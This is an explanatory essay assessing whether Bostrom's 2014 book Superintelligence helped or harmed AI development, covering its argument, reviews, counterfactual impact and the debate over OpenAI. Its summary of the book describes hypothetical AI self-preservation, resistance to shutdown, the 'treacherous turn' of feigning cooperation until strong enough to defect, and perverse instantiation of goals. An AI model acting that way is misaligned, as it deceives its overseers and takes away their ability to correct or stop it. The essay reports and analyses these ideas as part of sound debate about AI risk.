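# What the 2014 Book Superintelligence Changed in AI Development, and Whether It Helped

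## What the book argued and what counts as its effect

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers what might happen if people built machines much more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom argues that the first such machine could gain control over humanity's future and that nothing guarantees it would care about human beings, so researchers should learn how to control it before anyone builds it. Oxford University Press published the book in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September. It sold far better than dense philosophy usually does. Admirers credit it with bringing money, researchers and public attention to AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent harm, above all catastrophic harm, from advanced AI. Critics blame it for helping to motivate the founding of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, and for speeding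 up the race to build superintelligent machines. Others doubt that it changed much.

Judging between these views requires some knowledge of Bostrom's argument and a definition of "effect" that accounts for the other people making the same case in 2014.

### Bostrom before the book

Bostrom was 41 when the book came out. He was a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty and director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre he had founded there in 2005 with money from the futurist James Martin. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile, Khatchadourian (2015) traces Bostrom's interest in superintelligence to the 1990s, when he joined an online group of transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other limits of the human body). He wrote his first paper on it that decade. In 2002 he introduced the concept of existential risk, a risk of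 human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

According to Khatchadourian, the book began as a chapter in a broad survey of existential risks that Bostrom was writing, which also had chapters on topics such as bioengineering and nanotechnology. He came to find those problems less compelling while the AI chapter kept growing, and eventually he pasted it into a new file.

When the book came out, AI was in the early years of a revival. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had produced striking results since about 2010, mostly in recognising speech and images. But in late 2015 Khatchadourian wrote that AI systems could barely guide robots to open doors. Most of the book's first readers probably thought its subject was remote.

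### The argument, step by step

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He begins with how one might arise. Engineers might write an artificial intelligence, or copy the structure of a human brain into software and run it faster. People might also raise biological intelligence through genetic enhancement, connect brains to computers, or link many people and machines into a network. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal Futures, reports that Bostrom thinks AI is the most plausible route, partly because digital minds have large advantages over biological ones. An operator can copy a program, edit it, or give it more memory and processing power.

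Bostrom is cautious about when human-level AI will arrive. The median answer in a poll he conducted of AI researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. He concludes from such surveys only that it has a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and that it might come much sooner or much later.

The next step concerns speed, and here the book has something close to a formula. Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

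rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by skill, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As long as human engineers supply a steady effort and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence rises at a steady rate. At what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system begins to supply most of the effort itself, for instance by doing its own AI research. From then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. If effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty is constant, growth becomes exponential. If the difficulty also falls as the system improves, growth is faster still. This runaway process is called an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s.

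The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on recalcitrance, which nobody knew how to measure. If improvement gets harder as fast as the system gets smarter, there is no explosion. Brundage collects three doubts of roughly this kind. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that exponentially growing complexity might create a barrier for machines and humans alike, and noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading of the book, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds its progress, which casts doubt on the numerator of the fraction too. The economist Robin Hanson objected that innovation comes from many places at once, so he could not see how one project would improve vastly faster than the rest of the world.

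Bostrom writes that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded", but he thinks a fast one (minutes, hours or days) or a moderate one deserves serious attention, because a single project might then get so far ahead that it could dominate the world. He calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom's account of what a superintelligent system would do rests on two claims about goals. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Brundage illustrates it with an agent as clever as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would be strange, but the idea is not contradictory, and a designed machine need not have the motives that evolution gave people. If the thesis is right, high intelligence does not guarantee that a machine would see for itself what is worth wanting.

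The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would still find many of the same subgoals useful. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals intact, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would benefit from having more computers and from not being switched off. With enough power, it might turn the whole Earth into computing hardware without being hostile to anyone, because people and their cities are made of matter it could use. Neither thesis was new in 2014. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, had already named and defended both.

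Together, these steps lead to what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to make sure a superintelligence does what people want. Researchers now more often speak of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Much of the book is about apparent solutions and how they might fail. A machine told to make people smile may paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If it is forbidden to touch their facial muscles, it may stimulate the part of the brain that moves them. Bostrom calls these outcomes perverse instantiations because the machine does exactly what its designers asked for but not what they meant.

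Testing the machine first would not necessarily help. A weak system has reason to cooperate whatever its goals, because cooperation keeps its makers from shutting it down. Once it is strong enough, it can stop cooperating. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn", and because of it, good behaviour in the laboratory is poor evidence of good behaviour later. Restricting the machine to answering questions, as an "oracle", looks safer, but Bostrom suspects that a system searching hard for answers might contain goal-pursuing processes of its own.

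The philosopher Gregor Betz set out the book's reasoning as a formal argument map. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Betz (2017) states the central thesis as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. Bostrom is therefore not predicting catastrophe, and he attaches no probability to it. He also warns that many points in the book are "probably wrong", and admits in an endnote that he does not know which.

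In the last chapters, on strategy, Bostrom proposes a principle of differential technological development, under which society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He adds a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. He wants rival AI projects to collaborate, partly because competitors might neglect safety to finish first. Brundage finds these chapters lucid but abstract. He notes that Bostrom hardly says which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how companies in a competitive market could come to cooperate.

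### Sales, and the university's account of them

Within months, the book reached the top 25 on the New York Times bestseller list for nonfiction e-books, according to a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute. Endorsements from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman helped the book spread in Silicon Valley. A paperback edition of *Superintelligence* with a new afterword (Bostrom, 2016) followed in July 2016.

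The fullest account of the book's reach is *AI*, a case study by Bostrom's employer, the University of Oxford. Oxford submitted it to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, which Britain's public funders use to grade university research every few years. The university reports over 250,000 copies sold, translations into 31 languages, and an audience of over 7 million people.

Oxford had something to gain from large numbers. The grades help determine how much public research money each university receives, and a quarter of the overall grade in 2021 came from impact, meaning effects outside academia. Universities pick their own best cases and write them up themselves. The rules require that the research made a distinct and material contribution to the claimed impact, and assessors can ask for evidence, so inventing an impact would be risky. But the form has headings for the research, the impact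 and the corroborating sources, and none for rival explanations or harm. A department that mentioned either would weaken its own case and use up some of its 750 words.

The sales figure of 250,000 is more credible than the figure of 7 million. A publisher can confirm a sales total, and 250,000 is believable for a bestseller after six years, although none of the eleven sources listed in the submission is a sales statement. The 7 million may come from a TED talk Bostrom gave on the subject in 2015. The university lists 4.8 million views of the talk on TED's own site and 2.2 million on YouTube, which add up to 7 million. If that is the source, the figure counts someone who watched the talk twice as two people, and most of the viewers may never have opened the book.

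The evidence that readers changed their minds is even weaker. The University of Oxford says that "dozens of people" publicly credited the book with altering their view of the risk, and it quotes social media posts. One reader wanted to change fields and work on the control problem. The posts are real testimony, and some of these people may well have done what they said. But they chose to post and the university chose whom to quote, so they may not be typical of the book's readers.

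The submission also doesn't separate the book's effects from the institute's. The university credits the book "combined with work with researchers" at the Future of Humanity Institute for changes in public understanding, company policy and philanthropic funding. Some of its examples, such as evidence given to Parliament, involve the institute's staff more than the book. The submission also counts the orthogonality thesis among the core concepts the book developed, though Bostrom had published it two years earlier. The document is useful as a list of places to look for effects, but it cannot show how much the book itself contributed to any of them.

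### The first reviews

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, wrote one of the warmest early reviews in an academic journal. In his view, Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore the risks of superintelligence for now. He judged the book clearer and more rigorous than earlier writing on the subject, which was mostly conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books, and called it "by far the best work on these issues to date". He thought many critics in the press had missed its point by citing the limits of current AI, when Bostrom's claim was that the control problem is hard enough to justify starting work on it decades ahead. Brundage did object to the takeoff argument and the strategy chapters. He joined Bostrom's institute as a research fellow in 2016, the year after the review appeared. This makes him an early example of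 someone who took the book seriously and then went into the field, though he was already writing about the ethics of AI.

Ben Goertzel was building AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work) through an open-source project called OpenCog, so he had a stake in whether the book's argument was right. He also knew Bostrom and had organised a conference with him at Oxford in 2012. In a long review essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) makes two complaints that matter for judging the book's influence.

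The book's ideas were not new. Goertzel, who had followed Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings since the 1990s, found that Yudkowsky had already put forward every big idea in the book in blog posts, essays and mailing lists. Yudkowsky is the self-taught theorist behind what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Bostrom's contribution was to assemble the ideas systematically, as a good analytic philosopher would, and in a tone that people outside the subculture could take seriously.

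Goertzel's other complaint is that Bostrom slides from the possible to the probable. The formal arguments show that terrible outcomes could happen, but Goertzel thought the surrounding prose leaves readers believing they are likely. He pointed to the title of chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", and asked why there was no matching chapter on utopia. He remarked of the orthogonality thesis that what is possible "in principle" is seldom of much interest. He argued that engineers will build and teach a mind rather than pick one at random from all possible minds, and that the teaching may shape its goals. He also thought Bostrom gave too little attention to the chance that AGI would protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pathogens. He disliked the suggestion that an international project might have to isolate its scientists from the outside world, which he read as a wish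 to leave the future to a small elite. He still called it an excellent book and would have put it on a reading list of five or ten.

Brundage and Khatchadourian roughly agree that the book was not highly original. Brundage thought its analysis of AI safety was a real advance, but he describes it as an improvement on an existing literature, and Khatchadourian writes that the book "is not intended as a treatise of deep originality". If they are right, the effect to measure is mainly that of an Oxford professor presenting arguments that had circulated on the internet for years in an orderly form, in one volume from a famous university press. That could still matter a great deal, because a donor or a professor may act on an argument from Oxford after ignoring the same argument on a mailing list. But it makes it much harder to avoid asking what would have happened without the book.

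### What would have happened anyway

The book's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if it had never appeared. This is a stricter standard than the everyday sense of influence. Someone may change career because of the book, but its counterfactual impact on that career can be zero if a friend would have persuaded them a month later.

The size of the book's effect depends on what one imagines removing. If only the book disappears, Bostrom still has his chair, his institute and his 2012 paper, and Yudkowsky is still writing. Bostrom also has several years free, which he might have spent finishing the broad survey of existential risks, with a long chapter on AI. There would therefore still have been writing about AI risk without the book. Removing Bostrom's whole career would make a much larger difference, but that would measure the effect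 of the man and his institute. People who argue about "Bostrom's influence" can easily confuse these two questions.

The hardest cases involve overdetermination, where several causes were each enough to produce the effect. For example, a donor might give $6 million to AI safety after reading the book and having dinner with a physicist who made the same case, when either would have been enough to convince her. If only one of them had happened, she would still have given the $6 million, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Yet if neither had happened she would have given nothing, so it would be odd to say that nothing caused the gift.

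One way to hand out the credit is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the people who produce them. List every order in which the causes could have arrived. In each order, credit a cause with whatever its arrival adds to the total so far. Then take the average over all the orders. With two causes there are only two orders:

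| Order of arrival | The book adds | The dinner adds |
|---|---|---|
| Book, then dinner | $6 million | $0 |
| Dinner, then book | $0 | $6 million |
| Average (Shapley value) | $3 million | $3 million |

Each cause gets half, so the shares add up to the whole gift, unlike the two zeros. With three sufficient causes, each would get a third.

But suppose the donor had needed both the book and the dinner. Whichever came second would then add the full $6 million, so the averages would again be $3 million each, while the book's counterfactual impact would rise from nothing to $6 million. The Shapley value therefore doesn't show whether the donation depended on the book. It is a reasonable way to divide praise or blame, but counterfactual impact is the right measure of whether the book changed the course of events. Even then, a zero may mean only that other people were ready to do the same thing.

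In practice, the other causes seldom arrive in the same month. More often, something else would have had the same result later, so the book's effect was to make it happen sooner. If the dinner had come two years after the donor read the book, the book's effect would be that the money arrived two years earlier. That might matter little if the money sat in a bank, but a lot if it paid for the first students in a field, who then trained others.

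Bostrom's view of history makes timing important. In a thought experiment Khatchadourian describes, Bostrom imagines resetting history. The industrial revolution might come at another time or place, or not as a revolution at all, but after a hundred thousand years he would expect the same inventions to exist. He conjectures that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right about machine intelligence, it will arrive unless a catastrophe ends research, and a book can hardly change that. But a book can change when it arrives and what else is ready by then. A year's delay in safety research matters little if AGI is also delayed by a year, but it may matter enormously otherwise.

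### Good or bad by what standard

Even if all of that were known, deciding whether the book's effect was good or bad on balance would still require a standard. At least three are in use: whether the book lowered the risk of human extinction, whether it made the benefits of advanced AI arrive sooner, and whether it reduced the harm that AI does to people now.

People applying these standards to the same facts can reach opposite verdicts. If everyone agreed that the book brought AGI forward by one year and doubled the number of people working on its safety, someone who cares most about extinction would still have to decide whether the extra researchers outweigh the lost year of preparation. A person with a serious illness might welcome the earlier date for its own sake. Goertzel credits Bostrom with separating these points of view clearly. He says it matters a great deal to him personally whether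 a benevolent AGI comes in 2030 or in 2300, since he could hope to be alive in 2030, but that the gap may matter much less for humanity as a whole.

Bostrom puts humanity as a whole first, to an extreme degree. Khatchadourian reports his calculation that if there is even a one per cent chance that trillions of digital minds will flourish across the cosmos, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives. For anyone who accepts this calculation, a tiny change in the risk of extinction outweighs every other effect the book could have had.

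Most of the AI researchers Khatchadourian met were occupied with nearer problems such as privacy, unemployment, weapons and unsafe driverless cars, and many prominent ones regarded Bostrom's concerns as a distraction from them. By their standard, the attention the book drew to the far future could count as a loss. Bostrom, by contrast, told Khatchadourian he feared that the new interest in practical ethics would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", though he allowed that it might also build bridges between the two groups.

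People who judge the book by the same standard can still disagree about whether it helped. Goertzel also wants humanity to survive, but he thinks it fairly unlikely that AGI would kill everyone and fairly likely that it could save people from other dangerous technologies. If he is right, the book would have raised the risk of extinction by frightening people into slowing AI down, but lowered it by accidentally speeding AI up.

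## Three views of what the book did

### That it made the subject respectable in time

People who think the book did good usually start with its author's job. He was an Oxford professor with his own research institute, which made the subject harder to dismiss. In the decade before the book appeared, the best-known voice on AI risk was Yudkowsky, who had no formal credentials and was also known for his Harry Potter fan fiction. The Doof Media blog post *Superintelligence Manufacturing Credibility* (2015) observed that critics could dismiss the whole subject by describing him in one line, whatever the merit of his arguments.

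The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before 2014, donors, academics and officials who took the danger of superintelligence seriously risked looking foolish.
2. Bostrom argued carefully that the danger was real, and he did it from Oxford, so they could take up the subject without that risk.
3. Some of them did, years before anyone had built a system powerful enough to be dangerous.
4. Learning to control such a system is slow work, so an early start is worth a lot.
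5. Nobody else was about to give the subject the same standing.
6. Therefore the book made a catastrophe less likely.

Several well-known scientists endorsed parts of this when the book came out. In comments the Future of Humanity Institute published, the AI researcher Stuart Russell called the book "the beginning of a new era", and the astronomer Martin Rees thought it might change the minds of people who dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. Publishers collect such comments to sell books, but Rees's point was more or less the second premise. In its REF case study, a submission to Britain's research funders, Oxford makes the wider claim that the book drew other disciplines into what had looked like a problem for computer scientists. Philosophers could ask about the moral status of digital minds, political scientists about races between countries, and economists about whether an intelligence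 explosion would leave most people at subsistence level.

The first two premises are fairly easy to believe, although worrying about superintelligence became respectable unevenly. In 2017 an anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong claimed that most machine-learning researchers still thought people who worried about it were cranks. Another commenter, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, replied that his colleagues had debated the problem over lunch and expected it to matter eventually, but not with the models they had.

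The fourth premise depends on whether the early work addressed the right problem. Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on catastrophic risk, told the journalist Tom Ough that AI seems to be heading towards many systems rather than the single all-powerful agent in Bostrom's examples. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on Bostrom's institute, that Baum nevertheless thought it harsh to call the forecast a mistake, because little AI worth the name existed when Bostrom made it and the technology might still develop as he predicted.

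The fifth premise is the weakest, because it is about people who never got the chance to act. Ough admires the institute but thinks the world would have invented AI governance without it, though later and with fewer trained people. On his account, nineteen years of work by dozens of researchers brought the field forward, so the book's share of that effect must be smaller.

### That it helped to start a race

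Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence might give whoever controlled it power over the whole future. He meant this as a warning, but a rich and ambitious person who trusts himself more than his rivals could also take it as a reason to start an AI company.

The case for harm can be put this way:

1. Bostrom convinced some powerful readers that the first project to build superintelligence could dominate the world.
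2. Anyone who believes this, and distrusts the project in the lead, has a reason to build it first.
3. Some of these readers acted on that reason when they founded OpenAI.
4. A strong competitor leaves the leading developer less time to check its work, and publishing the results helps others to join in.
5. Making AI powerful is easier than making it safe, so a rush damages safety most.
6. Therefore the book made a catastrophe more likely.

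The last three premises draw most on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (Hoffman, 2017). Benjamin Hoffman belonged to the circle of people worried about AI risk and had once shared a house with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI. Hoffman writes that some people warned about superintelligence, and that others with money but no technical expertise listened and paid people they trusted to solve the problem, which he says made it worse.

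Hoffman divides the argument into two cases, because nobody knew in 2017 whether OpenAI's methods could lead to superintelligence. If they could, then without OpenAI, DeepMind, the London laboratory that everyone had regarded as the leader, would have had a comfortable lead. It could have stopped to check if it came close to something dangerous. With a credible rival, each side has to wonder whether the other will release an unsafe system first. If one team skips some precautions to get ahead, the other hurries too, because it trusts itself more than its rival. This can happen even if neither is reckless. Hoffman thinks the danger is greatest in a fast takeoff, because then there is only one chance to get safety right. If progress stays gradual, people may have time to correct their mistakes.

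Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's methods would stop making progress long before they reached superintelligence. In that case there would be no dangerous race, but OpenAI would draw attention away from people working on the real problem. He pointed to a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The grant was bigger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four AI safety organisations put together, and it bought a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who had come round to AI safety after earlier doubts. Hoffman worried as much about the use of Karnofsky's time as about the money. He also expected newcomers to find OpenAI first and mistake its work for the whole field.

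OpenAI's later success with ChatGPT makes the racing case more relevant than it looked in 2017, but Hoffman's essay doesn't show that the book was to blame. He says that arguments from people "like Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom" persuaded Elon Musk, and that a conversation with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis then spurred Musk to act. He doesn't say that Musk got the arguments from the book. Hoffman objects to what people did with the warning. He recommends *Superintelligence* to readers who want to understand the problem, and he cites a later paper by Bostrom on the dangers of publishing AI research openly.

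Hoffman also gives some evidence for the other side, noting that OpenAI employed researchers who cared about safety, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had worked together on a paper about concrete safety problems. But he couldn't see how safety work belonged in the same organisation as work to make AI more powerful. He reports that nobody he asked in the AI risk community would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion, though these were people he knew, and those who joined OpenAI presumably thought otherwise. He warns that his own view might change a lot.

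Yudkowsky later went much further, writing that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nothing else the people involved had done mattered as much. If he is right, even a small share of responsibility for OpenAI could outweigh all the good the book did. The same reasoning would also count against Yudkowsky, who had spread the same ideas for years before Bostrom's book appeared. But his statement is a judgement about OpenAI, and is not evidence that the company's founders needed the book.

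Ough offers a milder version of the charge. He thinks chief executives such as Sam Altman, who publicly praised the book, might be less aware of AGI's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Bostrom's remarks in 2014 also show how easily his subject could turn into advice on building AI. Alex, a magazine writer who interviewed him that year, recalls that Bostrom had come to London to speak in Parliament to MPs who wanted a technological advantage for Britain. By his account, Bostrom granted that a very powerful computer would be the best investment for that purpose, even though such machines would bring superintelligence closer. Alex recalled this ten years later, and it is not in the profile he published at the time.

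The case for harm most needs evidence for its second and third premises. Bostrom urged rival projects to collaborate, so his readers would have had to believe his account of the prize but ignore his advice. People do read books this way, but showing that they read this one so selectively requires evidence about particular people.

### Critics who care about other harms

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres also think that Bostrom's outlook does harm, but extinction is not their main concern. Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on discrimination by AI systems. Torres is a philosopher who supported and later turned against longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, argues that seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, supply the motive for building AGI.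 TESCREAL is an acronym for the seven movements.

Applied to the book, their reasoning comes to this:

1. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task. Nobody can test an "AGI" properly for safety, because nobody has specified what it is supposed to do.
2. Companies pursue it anyway, partly because people around them believe that it will bring either a vast and wonderful future or the end of humanity.
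3. Bostrom's book is one of the best-known statements of that belief.
4. Meanwhile, real AI systems harm people, often those with the least power, and help a few companies to become more powerful.
5. Talk of saving humanity from a future machine makes it easier for these companies to avoid answering for present harms.
6. Therefore the book, by spreading this outlook, did harm.

On this account, the people who warn about superintelligence and the people who rush to build it have more in common than they think. Both believe that AGI is coming and will decide the future. Hoffman wants money to move from OpenAI to institutes such as Bostrom's, but Gebru and Torres would see that as funding another part of the same movement. Their objection would still hold if the book had no effect on the race, so long as it drew attention away from people AI was already hurting.

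Their first premise is strong, and people who worry about extinction often say something similar about untested systems. The fifth is harder to prove, because attention is not necessarily fixed and a frightened politician may regulate both kinds of harm at once. To show that the book hurt work on present harms, a critic would have to find money, laws or researchers that would have addressed those harms if readers had been less worried about superintelligence.

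Gebru and Torres also trace the movements' values to twentieth-century eugenics. Torres found a 1996 email in which Bostrom, then 23, wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. According to Ough, when Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish the email, he published it himself in January 2023 with an apology and said he completely repudiated it. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as support for their view of longtermism. Oxford investigated and told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The episode is relevant to judging Bostrom and the movement around him, but it is little evidence of what readers did after finishing his book.

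Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, objects for another reason. She told Ough that much of the institute's research was of low quality and may have made it harder to understand global risk. In her view, researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce all the dangers, rather than treating AI, pandemics and climate change separately. Cremer shares Bostrom's goal of avoiding catastrophe but disagrees with his method. If she is right, the success of a book about one danger could have led bright people to think about all of them in the wrong way.

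### That it changed little

It is surprisingly hard to find anyone who defends this view at length. People seldom write essays about books that made no difference. But many of the pieces are in the writings of people who believe something else, and together they make a serious argument:

1. The book's main ideas were already in circulation.
2. AI was improving because of deep learning and cheap computing power, and DeepMind was already trying to build AGI.
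3. Better systems would have attracted investors and rivals whatever philosophers wrote.
4. They would also have worried people, since a danger is easier to believe in when the machines get visibly better each year.
5. Therefore the laboratories and the worry would both have arrived at about the same time without the book.

The first premise is true. I. J. Good's paper on what he called an ultraintelligent machine already described a smart machine designing a smarter one. Hackaday's *Musing On AI From 1964* (2026) recounts that Good opened with the claim that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. The idea that someone should build one soon was therefore fifty years old when Bostrom's book came out, and ambitious people could have reached it without him.

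Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* supports the fourth premise. The reviewer thinks Bostrom did more than any other writer of a book on the topic to move worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious", but gives OpenAI's products most of the credit for getting legislators' attention. He doesn't cite any legislators, so this last claim is an informed guess. He uses Bostrom's terms for these products, counting ChatGPT, released in November 2022, as an "oracle", which answers questions, and the customised versions that could take actions a year later as "genies", which carry out commands.

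A remark by Bostrom also supports the argument, because it suggests that progress in AI itself helped persuade people to take superintelligence seriously. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, he says people find this easier when AI gets better every year. If a sudden discovery had produced superintelligence almost at once, he says, people would have had far less time to prepare, and it would have been much harder to interest anyone in alignment.

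The argument goes wrong at the last step. The other premises show that the laboratories and the worry would probably have come eventually, but not that they would have come when they did. Without the book, some of the readers it alarmed might not have become worried until ChatGPT was released, up to eight years later. Whether that delay matters depends on what they did in those years.

The book may also have affected AI safety and the computing industry to different degrees. AI safety was a tiny field in 2014, so a handful of readers might have transformed it while making no visible difference to the enormous computing industry. But if one of those readers founded an important laboratory, the effect on the industry could still have been large. Someone could reasonably believe that the book had little effect on how fast AI improved but a large effect on how many people worked on its dangers.

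The programmer Terence Eden thinks the book changed too little, for a gloomier reason. Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, says that if he invented time travel, he would first go back and give everyone a copy. Bostrom's book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a helper. One sparrow says they should learn to tame owls first, but the rest go looking for an egg anyway. Eden asks why nobody listened. But the continuing AI race doesn't prove that the book had no effect, because a warning that fails to stop something can still leave people better prepared for it.

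### The view after ten years

Writers who looked back in 2024 or later mostly took the book's influence for granted. *What is AI superintelligence?* (2024), by the computer scientist Flora Salim, is typical. It calls the book "highly influential" in spreading the idea that AI might take over and destroy humanity, then turns to whether superintelligence is near. Salim thinks people needn't worry about a takeover in the short term and that safe superintelligence is feasible. The Quillette reviewer is more sceptical. He argues that Bostrom tacitly attributes human traits such as wanting and willing to computer programs, and that a great many things would have to go wrong for the predicted doom to happen. If he is right, some of what the book persuaded people to take seriously was a mistake.

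Alex's retrospective is more useful as testimony because he can compare his early and later reactions. In 2014 he found the warnings novel and a little implausible, and reported that human-level AI might be fifty or sixty years away. Ten years later, he notes, Hassabis was talking about five or six. The book began to look different as the expected date moved closer, but Alex does not say that the book itself changed his mind.

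He also remembers that Bostrom had little wish to campaign. Bostrom told him that academics who become famous for a cause spend the rest of their lives defending old work, and that at 41 he still hoped to do new research. So other people probably did much of the campaigning behind whatever the book achieved in politics or business.

### What Bostrom thinks

Bostrom is more cautious about his influence than his publicity suggests. The web page for his next book, *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024), credits *Superintelligence* with sparking a global conversation about AI. But when Ough asked him in 2024 about his institute's record, he compared it to the French Revolution and said it was "too early to tell" whether it had been good or bad, because reactions set off counter-reactions, and those set off more, so the final result is very hard to know. He did think that if it is better for humanity to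 be able to reflect on such questions, the institute had certainly helped to speed that up.

His answer was cautious, and although he was talking about the institute, it also fits the book. He told Ough that he had written the book because there seemed to be an urgent need to explore the risks and get other people working on them. Other people did start working on them, but he still would not say that the result was good.

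Some readers believe that Bostrom regrets the book. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, traces this belief to an interview with the British site UnHerd. A commentator, Jordan Chase-Young, circulated a transcript and said that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk and now feared that a frightened public would crush the technology. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to it, joking that Bostrom was "no longer the Antichrist". But Bostrom told Ough the following year that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking, and that people had mistaken the cheerful subject of *Deep Utopia* for a change of heart. He said he had written about the dangers first because that was more urgent.

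Bostrom still thinks the dangers were real. In Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he calls the present difficulties with alignment "an unfortunate vindication" and says it would have been better if he had been wrong. These remarks concern whether his argument was correct, but an author can be right about a danger and still make it worse by describing it.

According to Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), Bostrom published a calculation that year of what would be best for people who are alive now and will otherwise die of age or disease. He supposes that a superintelligence which shares human interests could cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. He concludes that building it could lengthen the average life even if the chance of extinction were as high as 97%.

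The arithmetic is simple. Suppose people today have about 40 years left on average, and that building superintelligence either kills everyone at once or gives them 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, the gamble gives a higher average whenever

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97%. Bostrom compares it to dangerous heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. He is not recommending that anyone launch a superintelligence immediately, since waiting to make it safer may improve the odds, and he deliberately leaves out the value of future generations.

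By this standard, delay means more deaths, so the book did harm if it slowed AI down without making it safer. Bostrom's earlier work put future generations first and would have given those deaths very little weight.

### The questions that divide them

No amount of evidence will settle which standard is right. But much of the disagreement is about things that happened, or would have happened, between 2014 and now:

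1. Who else could have made the same case, and how soon? If another writer or a famous scientist was about to do it, the book deserves less praise and less blame.
2. How much of the money for AI safety depended on the book? Donors who had already made up their minds don't count.
3. Did it bring in researchers who would otherwise have done something else, and did universities take the subject more seriously because of it?
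4. Did the public and politicians worry more because of Bostrom, or did they start worrying when they saw what chatbots could do?
5. Would Musk, Altman and the others have founded OpenAI anyway? Praising a book and acting on it are different things.
6. Did the book make the race to build AI faster, and by how much? Even if it helped to create OpenAI, the answer depends on how quickly DeepMind and other companies would have moved without that competition.

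## Other writers and events that might have done the same

People had been warning about intelligent machines long before 2014. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, wrote in *March of the Machines* (1997) that a machine takeover was almost certain. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the magazine essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", but neither he nor Warwick started a research field.

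Bostrom's book may have done better than other warnings because its argument was stronger and Bostrom was harder to dismiss. If so, the world might have waited years for another book like it. Or it may have succeeded because AI had improved so much by 2014 that people were ready to listen, in which case almost any competent warning might have worked. The other warnings from those years give some idea of which explanation is closer to the truth.

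### Yudkowsky's institute

In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its audience was mostly people who read long essays online. Few AI researchers followed its work, and some of those who examined it closely were not convinced. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, wrote a long critique in 2012 explaining why he would not recommend donating to the institute.

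But Yudkowsky did reach a few unusually influential people. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, became worried about AI after reading him. Tallinn then helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute, near Boston, in 2014. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also cited Yudkowsky's work in the 2010 edition of their standard AI textbook.

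Some people in the industry were worried too. According to *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg called superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". When Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, the founders made it promise to set up an AI ethics board.

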